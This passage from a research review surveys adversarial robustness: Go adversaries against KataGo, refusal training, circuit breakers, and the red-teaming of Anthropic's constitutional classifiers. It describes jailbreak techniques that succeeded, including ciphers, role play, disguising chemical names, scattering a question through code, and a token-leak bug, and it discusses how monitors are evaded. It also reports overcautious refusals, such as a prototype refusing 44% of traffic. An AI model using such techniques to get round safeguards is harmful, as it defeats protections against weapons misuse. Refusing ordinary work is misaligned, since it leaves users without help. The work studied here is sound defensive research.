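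Changing the type of noise is unlikely to help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that when each value receives independent noise from the same distribution, the bell curve is essentially the best choice as d grows. But Blum and colleagues require the guarantee to hold for every classifier that might be used with the noise. Methods that use the network's structure do not have to meet that condition, and one of them, SortNet, holds the certified record at 8/255.

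For image classifiers, the proofs rule out perfect robustness when categories overlap within the perturbation bound, robust learning from too little data in some settings, and ℓ∞ smoothing of large images with modest noise. None of them proves that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 must stay below 100%. The projected ceiling of about 90% is an experimental estimate, and no theorem explains why the record is 74%.

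### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers can place a filter in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a filter can always work. They assume that the filter's designers do not trust the model and can query it but cannot look inside it. The filter must let innocent prompts through with high probability and run much faster than the model.

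Researchers have proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a supply of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers have proposed several, whose security rests on standard but unproven assumptions. Two further theorems need weaker assumptions and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, which includes almost anything practical, but they involve a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example through a shared secret key.

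These results rule out a filtering method that works for every possible model. They do not show that filters must fail on models that companies have actually trained, because Ball and colleagues built the models specifically for their proofs and acknowledge that the main one may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. That is a reason to look for such weaknesses in real models, but not evidence that they exist. Ball and colleagues' broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, follows only if "safe" means a guarantee that holds for every possible model.

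The main theorem does not cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the designers of such a filter would have to make it trustworthy too, and could use it in place of the model. The first objection is serious, but the second is weaker because a filter only has to judge requests, and a developer may be willing to double the computing bill to add a system trained only for that. A developer who owns the model can also let the filter read the model's internal activity, whereas the theorem assumes the filter has no such access.

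Another option is to screen the model's answers. Ball and colleagues proved that output filters can also fail, even when they use more computation than the model, but their proof covers only cases where harm is difficult to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise, they describe output filters as "trivial to construct". Working instructions for a known weapon are probably closer to this second case, unless the attacker can get the model to disguise them.

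A filter also fails by the theorems' standard if an attacker can get harmful prompts past it. In the constructed models, the attacker can produce such prompts with little effort. No theorem gives the number of attempts, the skill or the money an attacker would need against a real model, so researchers have to measure these by attacking one. A filter that forced an attacker to spend months finding a single working prompt would still fail by that standard, but it could be enough to make most attackers give up.

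## Hardening a single model in Go and in chat

The image classifiers in the earlier sections all face an attacker who must stay within a perturbation bound. If that bound, or something peculiar to images, caused the slow progress, other kinds of model might be easier to protect. Research on Go programs and chatbots tests this possibility, because a single network must still withstand a determined attacker, but the attacker has no such bound.

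### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

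KataGo explores possible continuations before each move, and its strength depends on how many it examines, measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97% of games against it. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move, about 2,400 times as much search.

Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It wins against KataGo by luring the program into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo in the same way, and the strategy also works against other superhuman programs.

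This was the second weakness Wang and colleagues found. An earlier adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too soon, though only when KataGo did little or no search. Training that adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The team added a rule to KataGo that prevented the trick, then trained an adversary again, which produced the ring attack.

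### Three defences for Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) gives several reasons why Go ought to be easier to defend than images or text. An attacker can make only legal moves, the programs already play far better than people, and a program need not get worse at ordinary Go to resist tricks. Novices also easily learn to avoid the ring attack, so a superhuman program should be able to as well.

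KataGo's developer tried the first defence, training on known attacks. From December 2022, he started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that arise in the ring attack. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries against this version. One won with a variant of the ring, and the other exploited an unrelated weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer added positions from both to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the first adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the second's from 91% to zero. But the team trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had used, and it beat the May version in 75% of games.

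For the second defence, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it practised on. It still lost most games to the final adversary and to another they trained separately.

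The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of games to an adversary trained to beat it.

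The table gives the win rates at each level of search. The last column compares the adversary's total training with the program's. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program and adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compared with the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
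| | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Known attacks, December 2023: new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Known attacks, December 2023: two-stone attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Known attacks, May 2024: new ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds: final adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds: separate adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
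| | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% is high because the transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training. Its adversary started from the original adversary and needed about 409 more GPU-days. This result is therefore poor evidence that attacks take little compute, but it shows that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary in the nine-round experiment almost always lost once KataGo searched 4,096 positions, whereas the original attack had carried over easily to deeper search. However, the training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat. At equal search, the undefended 2022 version beat the nine-round version in 66% of games.

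The last column also makes the defender's position look worse than it was, because it includes all the computing used to teach KataGo Go. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The defender struggled because this resistance did not carry over to new attacks. The rings differed in their size, their position and the stones inside them, which hardly matters to a person. Amateurs can defend against all of these attacks virtually every time, but KataGo had to learn each variant separately. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if researchers can find attacks using less computing.

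### Teaching a chat model to refuse

Developers usually harden a chat model through refusal training. People compare safe and unsafe answers to the same requests, and the developer adjusts the model to prefer the safe ones. The model learns to refuse but keeps the ability to give the harmful answer, so a jailbreak only has to prevent the refusal.

Adversarial training extends this by training the model on attacked requests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared both methods with their own on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and attacks. The averages below cover nine attacks and the requests without an attack. MT-Bench measures the quality of ordinary answers on a ten-point scale.

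| Model and training | Harmful requests answered, no attack | Average | Under the most successful attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 57.8% | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 16.5% | 31.7% | 68.7% | 6.00 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 4.9% | 9.8% | 23.3% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 12.4% | 38.1% | 91.2% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 1.2% | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.00 |

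The adversarially trained model answered 7.8% of harmful requests under the one automated attack used in its training, but 68.7% under a different attack. KataGo similarly resisted only the rings it had trained on. The adversarially trained model's ordinary answers were also worse, though the comparison is not exact because the two Mistral models differed in other parts of their training.

Generating attacked prompts throughout training is also expensive, since a program has to search through possible texts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) instead alters the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. As with images, an attack finds a change δ, here of Euclidean length at most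 ε, that pushes the model towards a harmful answer, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error

L(g_θ(f_θ(x) + δ), y),

added up over the training prompts, where y is the harmless answer. This brings back a perturbation bound, now inside the network, where it is hard to tell which typed prompts a given ε covers.

The method still takes a lot of computing, about two-thirds of which goes to finding δ. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing for each training step by an average of 29.6% in language models that classify text. They found the attack on a smaller copy of the model and adjusted only a small set of numbers, 0.0118% as many as the model has weights. The defended models were moderately less robust than with the full method, so this is progress only in reducing the computing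 required.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues reasoned that a defender cannot list every prompt that might lead to a harmful answer, but can list the kinds of answer to prevent. Their method, which they call circuit breaking, therefore changes the activations that occur while the model is producing such an answer. It needs one set of harmful texts and another of ordinary conversations and correct refusals. At each step, training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and minimises

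c_s · max(0, cos(r, r′)) + c_r · ‖q − q′‖.

Here r and r′ are the activations of the original and the new model on a harmful text, and q and q′ are the same for an ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when r and r′ point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore turns the harmful activations away from their original direction, until the model can no longer use them to continue the answer. The second term keeps the ordinary activations where they were. The weight c_s starts high and falls while c_r rises from zero, until the two are equal at the end of training.

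The table shows large gains in robustness with almost no loss in ordinary quality. Another model, Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with related methods, answered only 0.8% of harmful requests on average. Zou and colleagues tested attacks not used in training, including one in which the attacker directly alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. They report that the Llama model with circuit breakers answered 9.6% of requests under this attack, though they call such an attacker unrealistically strong.

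Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the same kind of attack and succeeded every time. This shows that the original test had greatly underestimated the strongest attacker it included, the same error that led designers to overrate so many image defences. Schwinn acknowledges that the result may not carry over to people who can only type prompts, so it does not refute the other figures in the table. Rando and colleagues cite two other studies in which methods of this kind did not reliably prevent the unwanted behaviour.

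### Larger models

Better defences might be unnecessary if models became robust simply by growing. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this at FAR.AI in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using two families of language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. They adapted most of the models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, so that a successful attack was easy to recognise.

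Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably more robust. When classifying film reviews, the smallest model failed under almost every attack and the largest under fewer than 20%. When classifying spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million. On a third task, judging whether one word was longer than another, size made no difference.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attacker's text appeared in a slightly different place than in training, but no model reliably resisted the attack when the text appeared somewhere very different.

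Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computing an attacker needed to succeed on 2% of spam examples after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the relationship for each model size was roughly a line with a slope s below 1. Doubling the adversarial training therefore multiplied the computing an attacker needed by 2^s, which is less than two. Attackers had this advantage at every size tested, but the lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender. If that trend continues, attacks will eventually take more computing than defence. That forecast rests on a few simple tasks and on models that were small even in 2024.

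### Longer reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the tasks. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases the share of successful attacks tended towards zero as reasoning increased, but there were important exceptions.

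Later work found that this benefit depends on the model and the setting. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, obtained similar gains with smaller models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the intermediate reasoning was accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, for instance because it was trained on attacked data. Longer reasoning therefore seems to add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

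KataGo's search is a similar use of extra computing. Deeper search almost eliminated some attacks, but Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than it would need to beat an ordinary copy of itself. Search helps only if the program evaluates the resulting positions correctly, and KataGo misjudged the rings.

### Whether pictures were the obstacle

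These results give little support to the idea that images or pixel bounds were the main obstacle. In Go and in chat, developers could train a network to resist a known attack, often with modest resources, but researchers then found another attack that worked. The Go defences, though, came from one developer and one research group over about two years, so their failure is much weaker evidence that the problem is intractable than the long record on images is.

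Text may also be easier to defend than pictures, because a short prompt has perhaps a few dozen words to change, while a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values that an attacker can adjust slightly. An attacker can remove much of this advantage by writing a very long prompt. Howe and colleagues report attack success rates below 5%, compared with a failure rate of 26% under attack for the best CIFAR-10 classifier, but the attacks on text are probably further from the worst case. Rando and colleagues describe automated searches for adversarial text as close to random search, and note that people still find better jailbreaks by hand.

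Rando and colleagues discuss another reason for optimism, which is that the rule for a chat model can be simpler than the rule for an image classifier. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, so the right answer depends on the picture. A chat model should never give instructions for building explosives, whatever the prompt. But an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each seem harmless. It is also difficult to judge whether an answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave this to another language model, which may count a harmless answer as harmful or miss a harmful one, so success rates for jailbreaks are less reliable than those for image attacks.

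They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but distinguish this from worst-case robustness. Carlini illustrates the difference in Cognitive Revolution's interview *The Adversarial Mind*, where he says that to an attacker, 70% accuracy means "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. By the same calculation, an attacker whose tries each succeed 3.8% of the time, the average for Llama with circuit breakers, has an even chance of at least one success after 18 tries.

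Real tries are not independent, and some requests may never succeed. But a fixed model has the same defences on the eighteenth try as on the first, so an attacker can keep learning from failures. Tseng and colleagues suggest a Go program that updates itself while an adversary is still learning to exploit it.

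## Layered classifiers around a language model

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and add programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a defence of this kind from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They wanted to stop only universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without making the model too slow, expensive or unhelpful for ordinary users.

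This goal is based on what a novice would need from a chatbot to carry out a complex scientific process. The novice cannot check the answers, so a jailbreak has to work reliably. The process has many steps, so the jailbreak has to work on nearly every question. The answers also have to be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is not enough. The goal does not cover tricks that extract only a single answer.

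### From written rules to a stopped reply

The method starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the work, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes many requests for each category in the rules, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
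2. Programs paraphrase these examples, translate them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in different forms.
3. The developers train a language model on the examples as an input classifier, which judges the user's prompt. It also blocks attempts to teach the chat model a code.
4. They train a second one as an output classifier, which judges the reply while the chat model is still writing it.

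If someone finds a new kind of attack, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples. The rules about harmless content mattered as much as the others. Without examples of harmless content, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms, probably because they could not distinguish ordinary chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

The output classifier cannot wait for the end of a reply, because users see the text as it appears. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Write t₁, …, t_T for the tokens of a training reply, and let y be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training then minimises

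λ · L_next + Σ_k ℓ(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, t_k)),

where ℓ is the usual measure of error and the sum runs over every position k in the reply. L_next is the error in predicting the next token, which Sharma and colleagues include with weight λ to stop the classifier from fitting its examples too closely. As training proceeds, they gradually replace the estimate at each position with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, where one high score ends the reply for good.

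### A prototype that refused too much

The first test targeted a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to invite 405 people to attack it, and 183 actively participated over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants knew how the system worked. After their first submission, they learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

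Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Their headline figure of "over 3,000" reflects the low end of that range. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answer. By this standard, no report contained successful answers to all ten questions, and nine reports had more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five successes, and the most successful participant had six across all their reports.

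Even these counts may overstate how much dangerous information people obtained. A language model graded each answer against a list of expected points, and many participants exploited the grading. Some rephrased a question until it was almost innocent, while others asked for very long answers that were bound to include some of the points. One report, however, at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. It relied on a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers, which had worked, but a real attacker would still have obtained the information.

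The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A model can resist every attack by refusing every request, so this test could not show that a usable defence was possible.

### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then added many more harmless categories and training examples, reset the thresholds, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The new version covered only chemical weapons and guarded a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested it with a program that generated attacks by combining known jailbreaks, new ones and disguises such as ciphers.

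| | Prototype | Deployable version |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 synthetic prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Extra computing | High | 23.7% |

The extra refusals amount to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which Anthropic says is too few to be statistically significant. Chemists would notice a larger effect, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level test, though only 1.5% of those in an easier one.

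The fall from 86% to 4.4% is weaker evidence of robustness than the human test, because a fixed set of prompts cannot adapt to the defence. Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by including attacks aimed at classifiers and attack techniques absent from the training examples. They also set the thresholds to catch as many of their own jailbreaks as possible, which may have made the result look slightly better. In a further check, about 1.2% of the attacks produced harmful text before the output classifier stopped the reply.

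Neither test can substitute for the other. People attacked the first system for thousands of hours, but it was too restrictive to use, and the paper reports no comparable human attack on the usable one.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours in total on it. The 339 who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats.

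Anthropic added cash prizes during the first five days, when nobody cleared all eight levels. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Jan Leike announced on 9 February that someone had cleared them, but without a universal jailbreak. By the end, four participants had cleared every level. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another came close to a universal jailbreak but had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful methods included ciphers, role play, and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

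Anthropic argues that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate users who keep triggering them and fix any weakness it finds. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker could work for longer than a week and would not report a successful method.

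### Which goal is "tractable"

Sharma and colleagues conclude that "defending against universal jailbreaks while maintaining practical deployment viability is tractable." The claim covers only universal jailbreaks, not every harmful answer. They use "tractable" to mean roughly "achievable" and do not estimate how much progress further work would bring. Since a participant found a universal jailbreak days after the paper appeared, "defending" can only mean making such jailbreaks rare and hard to develop.

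The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed with this goal and thought that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The choice of standard can make the same defence look nearly useless or nearly perfect. If a jailbreak has a 50% chance of working on each of eight questions, independently, it has a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.5⁸) of working on at least one and a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸) of working on all eight. To have an even chance of getting all eight answers, the jailbreak would have to work on each question about 92% of the time.

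Sharma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a weapons project with 50 steps. They assume a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on their most successful participant, they also assume the model with classifiers gives a detailed answer to 60% of questions and a partial one to the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then 77%. Over 50 steps, the chance of success falls from about 8% without the classifiers to about 2 in a million with them, a factor of about 36,000. Their own simulation gives a median reduction by a factor of about 100,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that a real novice could recover from some mistakes by asking again.

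Both calculations treat the questions as independent, which they are not. A cipher that gets one forbidden question past the classifiers will probably work for others, and if the questions always succeeded or failed together, the chance of getting all eight answers would be 50%, not 0.4%. An attacker can also retry each question. With five independent tries at each, the chance of getting all eight answers is 78%. But retrying helps only an attacker who can recognise a good answer. Willison's objection therefore applies most to attackers with some expertise, who can put partial results together, and less to the novices the defence is meant to stop.

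### Judging the reply together with the prompt

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began work on a successor by looking for weaknesses in the first design. They found two kinds of attack that exploited its separate treatment of prompts and replies. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through harmless text, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user asks the model to disguise its reply, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so an output classifier that receives only the reply may not flag it.

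These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This loss makes a jailbroken model less useful to an attacker, but defenders cannot rely on it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports a later attack that evaded Anthropic's deployed classifier at least 92% of the time and reduced the model's capability by less than 5%.

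The test in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used only 25 harmful biology prompts, though the attack did about equally well on all three Claude models tried.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" to counter the attacks they had found. It judges the reply together with the prompt while the model is writing. In a new round of paid red-teaming, they counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found such vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt as with the older design. But the exchange classifier took 50% more computing, because a larger model had to read every reply.

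### A cheap first stage

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the larger classifier on all of them wastes compute. Cunningham and colleagues added a first-stage classifier that screens everything using about a third as much compute and passes roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one. Together, the two stages use about 43% (1/3 + 10%) of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the total reduction was 5.4-fold. A flag from the first stage only sends the conversation to the larger classifier, so the designers can make the first stage oversensitive without annoying users.

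They then replaced the first stage with something cheaper still. A probe is a very small classifier that uses the activations the chat model has already computed while writing. If ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(W · ψ_t + b),

where W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate language model needs about 8 billion. Because it reads activations, the probe falls outside Ball and colleagues' main theorem on filters.

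Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag. The second concerns replies that begin in the same way. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, since half of the examples that start like this are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by

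w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability and τ controls how uneven the weights are. Tokens with low scores count for very little, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless and react when the dangerous part begins. A confident false alarm in a harmless reply gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The decision is then based on a weighted sum of both scores, 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

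### Results for the successor

The table compares the four designs. The first row is a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| Design | Computing, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
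| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. The system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, the most compute-intensive of the four designs, and about 29 times less than the older design. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

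Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop does not come from the new architecture. Refusals also depend on how strictly a developer sets the filters for a given model. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" made Claude Fable 5 switch the user to a less capable model. The same question soon worked normally.

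The gain in robustness is less certain than the saving in computing, because the estimate of the gain depends on very few high-risk vulnerabilities. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 of them on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed some of the questions, the prizes and the guarded model between rounds. The final system is probably more robust than the first, but these figures do not show by how much.

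The total hours also don't show how long one successful attack takes, since they include the time of everyone who failed. Participants found four jailbreaks against the older design that drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such jailbreak against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

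The attackers in these tests were mostly outsiders with money to gain, which makes the tests more demanding than those in which designers of image defences attacked their own work. But Anthropic designed all of the tests, chose the questions, decided what counted as success and graded the answers with its own models, so independent teams need to run their own tests to check its results.

### When layers multiply and when they do not

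Layers are appealing because small failure rates multiply. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. But if an attack that passes one layer has a 50% chance of passing each later one, because the layers tend to share weaknesses, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, get through, 25 times as many. An attacker making independent tries would need 693 for an even chance of success in the first case, but only 28 in the second.

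Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of adding layers by replaying a sample of prompts from the prototype's red-teaming. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier cut successes by a factor of seven, and the output classifier cut them by a further factor of four. The output classifier's reduction may be smaller because it misses some of the same attacks as the input classifier, or because it is weaker. The results do not include the output classifier on its own, so they cannot distinguish these explanations.

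The layers are likely to share failures. Both classifiers learned from examples based on the same rules, so both are likely to miss what the examples leave out. An attacker who knows the design will also look for prompts that pass every layer, as the winners of the public challenge did with their ciphers. And a software fault outside the classifiers can make all of them ineffective, as when users received text after a classifier had raised a flag.

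The probe appears to fail more independently than another language model would. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, two classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and a classifier did. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, the red-teamers had not targeted the probe, and an attacker who did might find prompts that fool both it and the classifier.

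In the two-stage arrangement, an exchange that the first stage passes never reaches the second, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them and the failure rates do not multiply. If the first stage misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the system misses 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%, compared with 10% for the second stage alone. An oversensitive first stage that misses only 1% brings the total down to 10.9%. The cascade therefore saves computation, but the added robustness has to come from combining the two stages' scores.

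*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check Anthropic has since added, in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess the safety of the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the same model writes the reply and the assessment, a prompt that misleads it when it replies may also mislead it when it assesses the conversation.

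Even a check that comes too late to block a reply can make repeated attempts risky. The attacker with a 2.5% chance of success per try would almost certainly succeed eventually if failed tries had no consequences. If each failed try also carried a 10% chance of permanently losing the account, the chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 20%. An attacker who can easily open new accounts would regain much of the lost chance of success.

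## What outside testers found in deployed systems

Two organisations have published independent tests of several developers' safeguards. One is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tested more than 30 advanced models in its first two years. The other is FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that ran the scaling experiments on language models.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

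In December 2025, AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public summary of this testing. Its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had attacked, so none of the systems was secure by the standard of worst-case robustness. The jailbreaks reliably drew out forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

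The effort needed to find a jailbreak had nevertheless grown. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart by having an expert try to get answers about biological misuse from each. Jailbreaking the earlier system took 10 minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as much effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

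Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and AISI does not name them. Part of the difference may also arise because one weakness was publicly known, since a developer can fix a known weakness without making new ones harder to find. But the second expert had to invent something, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The need for seven hours of expert work would stop most casual misuse, though not a determined group that includes an expert.

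AISI credits the improvement to new methods of refusal training, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It found little sign that greater capability alone makes models more robust. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a graduate-level science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI concludes that the strength of a system's safeguards depends mostly on how much its developer invests in them. If so, the gains came from work on safeguards rather than from general AI progress, as we would expect if the problem were tractable.

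### A price for each model

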